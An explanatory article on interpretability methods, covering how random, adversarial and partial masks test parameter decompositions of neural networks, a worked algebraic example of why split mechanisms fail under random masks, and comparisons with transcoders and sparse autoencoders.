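Setting every source to 0 gives the causal-importance mask, $m_c=g_c$. It removes everything unneeded at once and tests whether the needed subcomponents are sufficient alone. The test measures only the output, which can be correct even if the network's internal behavior differs. Christensen and Smith decomposed a toy two-layer transformer that has to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat what followed it. With causal-importance masks, its predictions had a KL divergence of only 0.0001 from the original's, but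 the first layer's attention patterns differed by 0.385. This difference may be harmless, since only the final prediction counted in this task and a head with no active query or key subcomponents attends to all tokens equally.

Setting every source to 1 leaves everything unmasked. With the remainder included, this is the original network, so the error is zero by construction. The error tests whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights only when the remainder's source is set to 0 and the other sources stay at 1.

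*Rounded masks* keep a subcomponent whole if its score is above some threshold and remove it otherwise. A threshold of 0 fits the formula, with $r=1$ for every subcomponent that has a positive score and $r=0$ for the rest. A threshold of 0.5 does not fit, because a subcomponent with a score of 0.3 gets a mask of 0, which is lower than its score permits. Damage from this mask therefore does not show that the score was wrong.

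Stochastic masks draw each source uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so an unneeded subcomponent is half present on average. The draws are independent, so subcomponents that would normally be absent together appear in new mixtures with each draw. During training, one draw per input worked about as well as several. Braun and colleagues had used random removals only to check a finished decomposition.

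The two pairs from earlier show how the schemes differ. Suppose a scoring network wrongly gives both members of each pair a score of 0. The resulting errors, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, are:

| | One removed | All sources 0 | All sources 1 | Random sources, on average | Worst sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Backups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

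The causal-importance mask misses the cancelling pair, and removing one member at a time misses the backups. Random masks catch both but understate how large the errors can get. For the backups, half of all random draws show no error.

Christensen and Smith train on the causal-importance mask as well as testing with it, because random masks give a noisier training signal. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out of training because they found that including it makes it easy to get almost perfect scores without the decomposition capturing any more of what the network does.

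### Searching for a damaging mask

An adversarial mask comes from an optimizer that looks for the sources that do the most damage. The method is projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the sources in the direction that increases the error and puts back any that leave the permitted range. To evaluate a decomposition on a batch of texts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original network and record its predictions. Run the scoring network to get the scores $g$.
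2. Give every subcomponent and every remainder component a starting source between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the masks from the formula, run the masked network, and average the KL divergence $D$ from the original predictions over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to each source.
5. Move each source in the direction that raises $D$, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.
6. Clamp the sources, so that any below 0 become 0 and any above 1 become 1.
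7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a set number of steps, then report the KL divergence.

Clamping the sources keeps every mask between $g_c$ and 1, so the optimizer cannot touch a subcomponent that the scores protect. The gradient in step 4 reflects this too. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial r_c}=(1-g_c)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial m_c},$$

which is zero for a subcomponent with a score of 1 and small for one with a score close to 1.

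Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping the product of the learning rate and the number of steps at about 2, which means a learning rate of 0.1 for 20 steps or 0.05 for 40. If each step moves a source by roughly the learning rate, the source can then cross its whole range about twice, and a longer search makes finer adjustments. On 128 texts, 20 steps led to a KL divergence of 0.83 and 40 steps to 1.35, so an adversarial error means little without the number of steps used to find it.

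In this evaluation, each subcomponent's source is the same for all texts in the batch, which keeps the optimizer from exploiting noise in a single text. The search for sources starts over with every new batch.

Starting over each time would be too slow for training, which ran for 400,000 batches. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use *persistent* sources, which carry over from one batch to the next and are updated only three times on each. The updates use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes and keeps running averages of past gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01 and averaging constants of 0.5 and 0.99. During training, each of the 64 texts in a batch has its own sources at each of its 512 positions, about 1.3 billion sources in total. The text in each slot changes with every batch, so the sources have little time to adapt to any one text.

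Because the decomposition trains against persistent sources, it might push them to values where no small change increases the error. The adversarial error would then look low even though other masks would make it much higher. The evaluation therefore uses fresh sources and more steps.

A fresh search can also get stuck. In the backups example, if both are wrongly scored 0 and their sources start at 0.8 and 0.7, there is more than enough signal, so a small change to either source has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves towards removing both. The causal-importance mask would expose this mistake immediately. The gradient is rarely exactly zero in real networks, but the search still only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found, so failing to find a damaging mask proves little by itself. Finding one does prove that the scores or the components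 are wrong somewhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive. One improvement they suggest is to concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other texts in the batch. This should work well against a lookup table like the one described earlier.

### Masking all matrices or only some

The language model has 24 decomposed matrices, and a test can mask all of them or leave some in their original form. Masking all of them is the most direct test of the whole decomposition, but it is noisy because every matrix receives altered inputs from the ones before it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore added a second test that masks one matrix at a time while the others keep their original weights. This shows whether each masked matrix can replace the original, but it cannot detect errors that build up across layers, and it takes 24 runs instead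 of one.

The 2026 method combines the two. At each position in each text, it draws a number $k$ from 1 to 24, picks $k$ matrices at random and masks only those. This takes a single run and covers many mixtures of masked and original matrices. On average, about half of the matrices are masked at any position. All 24 are masked at only one position in 24, and practically never at every position of a text. The error therefore does not measure how the network performs with everything masked. Training uses this scheme for both random and adversarial masks.

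Mixing masked and original matrices also blocks a form of cheating that Christensen and Smith encountered. They decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Two sentences don't require most of the network, so a decomposition can easily reproduce the outputs with computations that the original network doesn't perform. A few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" to the output, and nearly everything else could get a score of 0. As with the lookup table, unused subcomponents can make up the difference from the original weights.

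Such a decomposition can pass when the causal-importance mask covers every matrix, because the invented last layer then runs in the conditions it was built for. It is more likely to fail when the original last layer is restored and only earlier matrices are masked. The earlier layers must then pass on the information that the original last layer needs, which they won't do if their scores are near 0. Christensen and Smith gave these partial tests 100 times the weight of their other masking tests. Their decomposition used 96 subcomponents across the two sentences. Suppressing the directions of one or two of them in the original network sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for the athlete in one sentence and had little effect on the other sentence. This supports the view that the original network uses these directions, although two hand-picked sentences are limited evidence.

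### Average and worst-case error

The table compares the schemes by how many times the masked network must run on each batch. Each scheme also needs one run of the original network and one of the scoring network.

| Scheme | What it tests | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, without the remainder | Whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights | 1 run | Whether the scores are right |
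| Causal-importance mask | Whether the needed subcomponents are enough alone | 1 run | Cancelling pairs, lookup tables, invented computations |
| Rounded mask | The same, with each subcomponent fully on or off | 1 run | The same; a threshold above 0 also breaks the permitted limits |
| Stochastic masks | Typical mixtures of partial removals | 1 run per draw | Rare, very damaging combinations |
| Adversarial masks | The most damaging combination the search can find | 1 run and 1 backward pass per step | Failures that small changes don't lead to |
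| Random masks, one matrix at a time | Whether each masked matrix works in the original network | 24 runs | Errors that build up across matrices |
| Random masks, random subset of matrices | Mixtures of masked and original matrices | 1 run per draw | Masking everything at every position |

Random masks can produce a low average error even when some permitted masks cause very large errors, because independent errors mostly cancel out. For example, a model might have 1,000 subcomponents with scores of 0, half of which each raise its raw score for a token by 0.01 while the other half each lower it by 0.01. With all of them present, their total effect is zero. Under random masks, the total is typically off by about 0.09, which changes the odds of that token by around 10%. An optimizer can keep the 500 that raise the score and remove the 500 that lower it, which brings the total to 5 and multiplies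 the odds by almost 150. That total is about 55 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic number of random draws would come near it.

Random masks also almost never test what happens when nearly all unneeded subcomponents are removed together. With around 10,000 subcomponents in use, the average of their random sources almost always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. This may explain why adding adversarial masks to training helped most at small values of $r$ when Bushnaq and colleagues compared two otherwise identical runs.

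At the end of training, the decomposition had a KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under persistent adversarial masks, both on random subsets of the matrices. A separate evaluation with fresh adversarial sources gave 0.93. The gap between random and adversarial masks was more serious in decompositions trained only on random masks, where the adversarial search found permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

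## Why a split mechanism fails under random masks: a worked example

Feature splitting lowers the number of active components without improving the explanation of the network. Masking should expose it, because the narrow components that count as unneeded on an input can stay partly on and interfere with the one that is needed. For a mechanism with only two dimensions, we can calculate the size of this interference exactly.

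Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a case. A mechanism that should be split into two subcomponents is instead split into many, each aligned with the activations from one training input, and only one of them counts as important at a time. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explanatory post from 2025, gives a version in which the mechanism leaves a vector in a plane unchanged. Neither source includes a calculation of the error, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

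### Two decompositions of the same matrix

The weight matrix is the 2×2 identity matrix $I$, so the output should equal the input. The inputs are $K$ vectors of length 1, spaced evenly over a half circle:

$$x_k=\Big(\cos\tfrac{\pi k}{K},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi k}{K}\Big),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1.$$

A half circle is enough because a rank-one matrix that gives the correct output for $x$ also does so for $-x$. The error is the squared distance between the masked output and the original output.

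The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, which read and write two perpendicular directions $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$I=e_1e_1^\top+e_2e_2^\top.$$

The remainder is zero. Any input that doesn't lie exactly along one of the two directions needs both subcomponents, so both get a score of 1. That leaves nothing to mask, so the error is zero.

The split decomposition has one piece per input, $P_k=x_kx_k^\top$. This piece measures how far the input points along $x_k$ and writes that multiple of $x_k$. On input $x_j$, the piece $P_j$ has a score of 1, and every other piece has a score of 0. The causal-importance mask removes everything except $P_j$, which leaves

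$$P_jx_j=x_j\,(x_j^\top x_j)=x_j.$$

The split decomposition gives the exact output with one active component instead of two, so a penalty on high scores favors it. More pieces also help with inputs between the listed directions. If the scoring network picks the nearest piece, the squared error is at most 0.038 for $K=8$ and 0.0096 for $K=16$. Finer splitting therefore looks like a steady improvement when this mask is the only test.

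### What the pieces add up to

For $K=4$, the pieces are

$$P_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_1=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_3=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

They add up to $2I$, twice the original matrix, so the remainder has to be $-I$. In general, the diagonal entries of the sum are $\sum\cos^2(\pi k/K)$ and $\sum\sin^2(\pi k/K)$, which both equal $K/2$, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. Therefore

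$$\sum_k P_k=\tfrac K2\,I,\qquad \Delta=\Big(1-\tfrac K2\Big)I.$$

With eight pieces, the remainder is $-3I$, three times as large as the matrix being decomposed and opposite in sign. Training penalizes large remainders, but a decomposition can avoid this penalty if two ordinary subcomponents serve as filler and score 0 on every input. If their masks are drawn independently, the expected error is the same as with a single remainder.

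### Random masks

Take $K=4$ and the input $x_0=(1,0)$. The piece $P_2$ ignores this input, but $P_1$ turns it into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $P_3$ into $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The masked output is

$$(1,0)+m_1\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big)+m_3\big(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\big)-m_\Delta(1,0).$$

If the random masks are $m_1=0.8$, $m_3=0.4$ and $m_\Delta=0.3$, the output is $(1.3,\,0.2)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The average over many draws is still correct. Each mask averages one half, so on average the two pieces add $(\tfrac12,0)$ and the remainder subtracts the same amount.

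This holds for any $K$: the mean output is $x_j$, and the error comes entirely from the spread around it. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and the variances of independent masks add up. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\frac1{12}\Big[\sum_{k\ne j}(x_k^\top x_j)^2+\Big(\frac K2-1\Big)^2\Big]=\frac1{12}\cdot\frac K2\Big(\frac K2-1\Big).$$

The sum over the other pieces equals $K/2-1$ because the sum over all pieces is $x_j^\top(\tfrac K2 I)\,x_j=K/2$, and $P_j$ contributes 1.

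| Pieces $K$ | Remainder | Expected squared error, random masks | Largest squared error | Outputs with the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0$ | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | $-I$ | 0.17 | 1 | $2x_j$ or $0$ |
| 8 | $-3I$ | 1 | 9 | $4x_j$ or $-2x_j$ |
| 16 | $-7I$ | 4.7 | 49 | $8x_j$ or $-6x_j$ |

With eight pieces, the typical error is as large as the output. The remainder causes three quarters of it and the other pieces cause one quarter. Most of the error changes the length of the output or flips its sign, and only one twelfth is perpendicular to the correct direction.

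Bushnaq and colleagues write that the interfering subcomponents make the output too large and turn it in the wrong direction. If the remainder is switched off, the output is indeed too large on average, at $2.5x_j$ for $K=8$. If the remainder is also masked at random, the average output is correct, so averaging the outputs before comparing them with the original would hide the problem. The test has to measure the error of each draw and then average the errors.

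The adversary does best by either keeping all the unneeded pieces and removing the remainder, which gives $\tfrac K2x_j$, or doing the opposite, which gives $(2-\tfrac K2)x_j$. For eight pieces, these outputs are $4x_j$ and $-2x_j$, each with an error of length 3. The largest error is always less than 12 times the random average, so random masks are enough to detect this kind of splitting. They would miss many small effects that cancel in a typical draw, but here the pieces all push the output along $x_j$, and the remainder is one large component with a single mask.

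The same masks do this damage on all $K$ inputs, so an adversary that must use one set of sources for a whole batch does as much damage as one that can choose sources separately for each input.

### Rescaling the pieces does not help

Shrinking every piece to $\tfrac2K\,x_kx_k^\top$ makes the pieces add up to the identity, so the remainder is zero. But the causal-importance mask then gives $\tfrac2K\,x_j$, which for eight pieces is a quarter of the correct output, with a squared error of 0.56. Random masks produce a smaller error because they keep half of each other piece on average, which makes up part of the shortfall. The average output is $0.625x_j$ and the expected squared error is 0.16.

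Raising the scores fixes the output but removes the reason for splitting. Every piece that responds to $x_j$ contributes to the correct answer, so all of them have to stay fully unmasked. With eight pieces, seven components are active (the eighth is perpendicular to the input), while the correct decomposition needs two.

The argument doesn't require the mechanism to be the identity. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* also describes a network that stores the time of day as an angle and has a "three hours later" mechanism that rotates it by 45°. If each piece writes the rotated $x_k$ instead of $x_k$, every error above stays the same, because rotation doesn't change lengths.

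### The general argument

The argument against splitting has four premises:

1. Each narrow piece gives the right output on its own inputs when all the other pieces are off.
2. At least one piece also responds to an input on which it counts as unneeded.
3. The masks of unneeded components can take any value between 0 and 1, and the scoring network can't influence which.
4. The rest of the network passes the resulting interference on to the output.

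Some permitted masks therefore give a wrong output. Small changes to those masks also give a wrong output, so random draws will sometimes produce one that fails. A decomposition whose components don't interfere with each other avoids this error, so training should favor it unless splitting reduces the number of active components enough to make up for the error.

Splitting a linear mechanism into enough pieces guarantees interference. A rank-one piece has zero output on another piece's input only if its read direction is perpendicular to that input. In a plane, a third piece would need a read direction perpendicular to two inputs that span the plane, and no such direction exists. In $D$ dimensions, at most $D$ pieces can all have zero output on each other's inputs, however the read directions are chosen.

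The masks need to vary freely because otherwise the scoring network could do part of the mechanism's computation. In the split decomposition, the scoring network identifies the input's direction by selecting the matching piece, and the pieces only output the answer. Random masks make this selection unreliable because they turn the rejected pieces back on at random strengths.

Earlier versions of the argument relied instead on the requirement that parameter components add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues argued that a transcoder could split a linear map into ever more latents, but that parameter components could not multiply in this way because they would no longer meet this requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this reasoning in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The plane example shows that the requirement isn't enough, because filler can always restore the sum.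 Braun and colleagues knew about this loophole. In the appendix of their paper, they imagine a set of expert networks, each trained for one task and unrelated to the mechanisms of the original, plus a last component that makes up the difference. Their strict condition on removing unneeded components rules out this decomposition, but their method did not train on masks that enforce the condition.

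### One memorized component per data point

The lookup table described earlier takes splitting to its limit, with a separate component $\theta_x$ for every training input $x$. Let $\theta$ be all the weights of the original network. The last component is then $\theta-\sum_y\theta_y$, where the sum runs over all training inputs. On input $x$, random masks give the average weights

$$\theta_x+\tfrac12\sum_{y\neq x}\theta_y+\tfrac12\Big(\theta-\sum_y\theta_y\Big)=\tfrac12\,(\theta_x+\theta).$$

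This is halfway between the memorized weights and the original ones. Both give the right output on $x$. For a single linear map, the point halfway between them does too, which is why the average was exact in the plane. A network with nonlinear layers may give a wrong output at that point. Individual draws also scatter widely around this average. If the memorized components resemble one another, the last component grows in proportion to their number. In the plane, a million pieces would leave a remainder about 500,000 times as large as the mechanism.

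Turning on just two memorized components together can make the output wrong. With four components in the plane, $P_0$ alone gives the correct output for $x_0 = (1,0)$, but turning on $P_1$ as well changes the output to $(1.5,\,0.5)$.

A complete lookup table would not have fit into the decomposition of the language model, because training covered about 13 billion token positions, more than 300,000 for every subcomponent the method started with. The practical risk is that the decomposition splits some mechanisms into a moderate number of pieces.

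### Where the premises can fail

Pieces that don't respond to each other's inputs pass the test, as they should. With $K=2$, the inputs are perpendicular, the remainder is zero, and the two pieces are the correct decomposition, with one needed on each input. If a network only receives inputs along those two directions, its behavior on them is the same whether it has one two-dimensional mechanism or two separate ones.

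In more dimensions, there is more room for splitting. If $K$ unit vectors are spread evenly through $D$ dimensions, the same calculation gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac1{12}\cdot\frac KD\Big(\frac KD-1\Big).$$

Splitting a 100-dimensional identity into 110 pieces then gives an error of only 0.009, while splitting it into 200 pieces gives the same error as four pieces do in the plane. Splitting can also save many more components than it does in the plane, because an input may need up to 100 components in an unsplit decomposition and only one in the split version. The argument is therefore strong against splitting a mechanism into many times more pieces than it has dimensions, but weak against splitting it into slightly more.

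Later layers may also remove the interference. For example, a toy network maps five features to two dimensions and back to five outputs, then applies a ReLU. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains that the second matrix has rank 2 but can still be split into five subcomponents, because the ReLU removes most of the interference between them. This split is correct, since the network relies on the ReLU to keep its features separate. But an invented split would also pass the test if later layers happened to remove its errors.

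Normalization can also hide part of the error. If the next step rescales every vector to length 1, the output $4x_j$ becomes $x_j$, which is correct, but $-2x_j$ still has the wrong sign. With four pieces, keeping $P_1$ and the remainder while removing $P_3$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Rescaling leaves this vector 45° away from the correct direction. In a transformer, an MLP or attention layer adds its output to the residual stream before the next normalization, so a change in length usually has some effect.

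*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a trained version of the plane example. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the plane of the five-feature toy network and gave the method 20 subcomponents for that matrix. The five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, as in the case $K=5$. A five-way split would have an expected squared error of 0.31 at that matrix for features of length 1. The method found two subcomponents that add up to the identity and shrank the others to almost zero. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it found 10 subcomponents. Braun and colleagues' method, which doesn't train on random masks, did not find the correct mechanisms in this network.

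Another toy network in the same paper did show partial splitting. One of its matrices has rank 50 and handles 100 features. With a suitable penalty on high scores, the method found 50 subcomponents that were all active together. When the penalty was too strong, it found roughly one subcomponent per feature, and many of these also had small scores on other features. The highest scores fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error was high, so the masking tests detected the problem.

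In a later post about their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this result to a bug that allowed negative causal importances. They add that it came from a stronger penalty, not from a larger number of available subcomponents. A negative causal importance permits a negative mask, which subtracts a component instead of turning it down, so the masks were no longer confined to values between 0 and 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the splitting "largely disappeared" once the bug was fixed. Some splitting may therefore remain under correct masks, which would be unsurprising when the penalty is strong enough to outweigh a small error.

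The size of the penalty matters because the argument is exact only under ideal conditions, which Bushnaq and colleagues list in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*: no noise from sampling batches, unlimited numerical precision, and no effect from inactive mechanisms. Under these conditions, any penalty above zero should make the desired decomposition the best one available. In real networks, inactive mechanisms in superposition cause a little interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest keeping the reconstruction error no larger than this interference could plausibly explain, so a split whose error stays below that level would pass.

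Gradient descent may also fail to find the best decomposition, and an adversary may fail to find the worst masks. In the plane example, setting every source to one half gives exactly the right output, so a search that starts there gets stuck, as it can with the backup pair. With eight pieces, it misses permitted masks that have a squared error of 9. Random starting points avoid this particular problem.

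## Applying masking tests to sparse dictionaries

Random masks reveal a split weight decomposition because the unneeded pieces still respond to the input. In a sparse dictionary, by contrast, the encoder sets most latents to exactly zero on any given input, and zero multiplied by a mask is still zero. Masking inactive latents therefore leaves the output unchanged, whether the masks are fixed, random or adversarial.

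The plane example shows what such a test would miss. Suppose a transcoder has to reproduce the identity matrix on eight inputs $x_0,\dots,x_7$ of length 1, spaced evenly over a half circle. Give it one latent per input:

$$z_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x_k^\top x-0.924}{0.076}\Big),\qquad \hat y=\sum_k z_k\,x_k.$$

Neighboring inputs are 22.5° apart, so their dot product is about 0.924. On $x_j$, only the latent $z_j$ is active, with a value of 1, so the L0 is 1. The output is exactly $x_j$, and masking the seven inactive latents causes no error. When the weight matrix was split in the same way, random masks gave an expected squared error of 1, and the worst masks gave a squared error of 9.

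In the transcoder, the encoder's threshold selects the matching latent before the masks are applied, so the masks cannot change which one is selected. The latents also don't have to add up to the original weights, so there is no large remainder that would reveal the split. A complete lookup table also passes. It has one latent for each training input, whose decoder vector is the MLP's output on that input.

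An inactive latent doesn't show that the corresponding information is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to *absorption*, in which a specialized latent takes over part of a broader one's role. A latent for animals might stay inactive at the word "dog" because the latent for "dog" already adds the animal direction.

A test that a dictionary can fail must therefore change something else, which it can do by masking active latents, letting inactive ones contribute, or changing the encoder's input.

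### Masking active latents

Under the usual L0 count, every active latent counts as used, so there are no unneeded ones to mask. Researchers would have to score the active latents on each input, as causal importance does for subcomponents, and then mask random subsets of those with low scores. This could expose two active latents that cancel out, but not the lookup table, because the only latent active on each input is needed.

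No one appears to have published exactly this test. In the closest experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then masked random sets of each kind and inserted the resulting reconstruction into the model. They masked four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often, but masking stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

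These sets came from the whole dictionary, so most of the masked latents were already zero at any given position. At the average firing rates, masking 1,000 stable latents removes about four active ones per position, and masking 4,000 unstable latents removes about seven. The experiment compares two kinds of latent and doesn't test which latents are unneeded on a particular input. A weak effect doesn't show that the unstable latents are meaningless, because together they span a subspace that recurs from run to run, even though the individual latents rarely do.

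### Letting switched-off latents contribute

Masks can also act on the encoder's raw scores, before the encoder switches latents off. Let $p_i$ be the raw score for latent $i$. Latents the encoder selects keep their scores, and every other latent contributes $m_ip_i$ instead of zero. This is the closest counterpart to masking subcomponents, which have no threshold of their own.

The test can expose splitting in a *TopK* dictionary, which keeps the $k$ largest positive scores and discards the rest. In the plane example with $k=1$, no threshold, and scores $p_k=x_k^\top x$, the transcoder selects only the first latent on $x_0=(1,0)$ and gives the correct output. Including all the other positive scores changes the output to about $(2.5,\,1.2)$.

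However, a correct dictionary can fail too. The absolute value of a number is

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and a dictionary with these two latents computes it perfectly. At $x=1$, the second latent has a raw score of −1. Letting it contribute in full gives an output of 0 instead of 1. The ReLU is part of the computation here, and nobody expects an ordinary MLP to work with its inactive neurons switched on. One could let in only positive scores, but then the transcoder with thresholds would pass again, because its unselected scores are never positive. The restricted test is therefore informative only for dictionaries that discard positive scores, as TopK does.

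No one seems to have published results for this test either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which TopK dictionaries were trained with one value of $k$ and run with another. Raising $k$ slightly improved the reconstruction, but raising it further made it substantially worse. The effect on the language model's loss was milder. The extra latents were added at full strength, largest first, so the experiment did not cover random or adversarial combinations. The paper interprets the result as overfitting to the training value of $k$. The result could also reflect split features, but training had given the encoder no reason to make the scores outside the top $k$ useful.

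### Changing the encoder's input

Replacing earlier layers with their transcoders changes the input to later encoders, which can turn inactive latents on and active ones off. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in their four-layer language model, comparing their weight decomposition with transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues began with transcoders trained in the usual way, to predict each MLP's output. They replaced all four MLPs at once and plotted the rise in cross-entropy loss against sparsity. The comparison depends on how one counts components, because they differ in size. In this model, a per-layer transcoder latent has 1,536 parameters. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840, and so does a cross-layer latent that starts in the first layer and writes to all four. They therefore counted active components per module, active components per reconstructed MLP, and active parameters. At a given sparsity,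 loss rose less with the weight decomposition than with the transcoders by all three measures.

It also had an advantage in training, because its objective was to preserve the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to minimize the KL divergence at the output, with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer and position. They used three protocols for both training and testing:

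- With *clean inputs*, transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each encoder receives the residual stream that the original model computes.
- With *error-carrying inputs*, transcoders also replace all four MLPs, but each encoder receives the stream as the earlier transcoders have changed it.
- With *single-layer replacement*, one transcoder replaces its MLP and the other three MLPs stay.

A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would do equally well on all three. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and for the weight decomposition, which kept every MLP subcomponent with a causal importance above zero.

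| Decomposition | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with error-carrying inputs |
| Transcoders trained on error-carrying inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32–0.42 across all three tests | |

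A rise of 0.18 in the loss lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 16%, while a rise of 3.5 divides it by 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues report a 3- to 20-fold gap between matched and mismatched tests.

Transcoders outperform the weight decomposition in several of the matched comparisons. With clean inputs and 16 active latents per layer, their loss rises by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight decomposition. With 32 active latents, the transcoders' loss rises by 0.18. Transcoders trained one layer at a time also do better when they replace a single layer.

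### Compensation or an unfair test?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors. If the transcoder in the third layer learns to correct a typical error from the second, it will make the same correction when the error is absent. The output is then right only when all the transcoders run together under the training protocol, and no single transcoder describes what its MLP does. On this view, the weight decomposition has higher loss in some matched tests because it does not compensate for errors in this way.

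The opposing view is that the test is unfair, because a transcoder is an approximation fitted to certain inputs and the mismatched tests give it different ones. The weight decomposition was trained more broadly, with masks on random subsets of the matrices, so its training included mixtures resembling all three protocols. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute its stability both to this training and to the fact that its subcomponents are parts of the original weights and run through the original nonlinearities. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the transcoders differed from the weight decomposition in both respects. Training transcoders on random mixtures of original and replaced layers would help to separate them.

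The fairness objection is weaker for transcoders that fail on clean inputs, because the MLP receives those inputs in the original model, and a transcoder should describe the MLP accurately on them however it was trained. Failure on inputs that carry errors is easier to excuse as fragility, but unfamiliar inputs alone probably don't explain why the transcoders trained together did worse. Inserting all four of them raised the loss by about 3, compared with less than 1 for the transcoders trained one layer at a time, which had also received only clean inputs during training. Training all four against the final output lets one transcoder offset another's errors even when every encoder receives clean inputs.

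This evidence comes from transcoders trained on the model's final predictions. The three-protocol experiment did not include the more common kind, which is trained to match each MLP's output on clean inputs. That training does not reward a transcoder for correcting errors from other layers.

Compensation does not always appear. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to make a base model imitate a related reasoning model. Restoring more of the reasoning model's own layers steadily lowered the KL divergence. If the later adapters had been correcting errors from earlier ones, restoring an earlier layer could have made the predictions worse. But the adapters had less to approximate than a full replacement would, since the base model already agreed with the reasoning model's top prediction about 61% of the time.

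### Right outputs by the wrong route

Training each transcoder to match its own MLP limits how far its mechanism can differ from the MLP's, because it must reproduce that layer's output using a single nonlinearity. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism. The original network in the toy model takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector. On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly the correct latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$.

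Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder learned a latent for this particular input, which contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^\top x-b).$$

The latents for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. A single new latent was active on $p$ instead of three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. Memorization depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and the strength of the penalty. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the new latent describes a mechanism that doesn't exist.

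Changing the input slightly reveals the problem. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the output on $p$ is correct. Lowering the first entry from 1 to 0.9 changes the start of the correct output to $(0.9,1,1)$. If the other latents stay off, the memorized latent gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$ instead. Masking inactive latents on $p$ itself would reveal no error.

The *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that gives each output's response to a small change in each input, captures such differences for all small changes at once. In Olah's experiment, penalizing the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's removed the memorized latent, although some other latents remained slightly off. Olah presents this as preliminary. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable, because superposition adds small effects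 to the MLP's Jacobian that a good description should leave out.

In real models the match is poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the similarity of the two Jacobians on a scale where 1 means identical up to size and 0 means unrelated. For a transcoder of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Almost all of this came from latents that each nearly copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. This doesn't prove that those latents are wrong, since the Jacobian covers only small changes and Olah's point about superposition applies here too.

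Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not always preserve a model's behavior better. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLP and added a trained linear map to its output. This method reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did but gave a lower KL divergence from the original model. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

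A network with known parts allows a more direct check. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder latent was 0.709, an angle of about 45°. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. The transcoder had enough latents to copy every neuron, but it could reconstruct almost perfectly without finding the right directions. Shi and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

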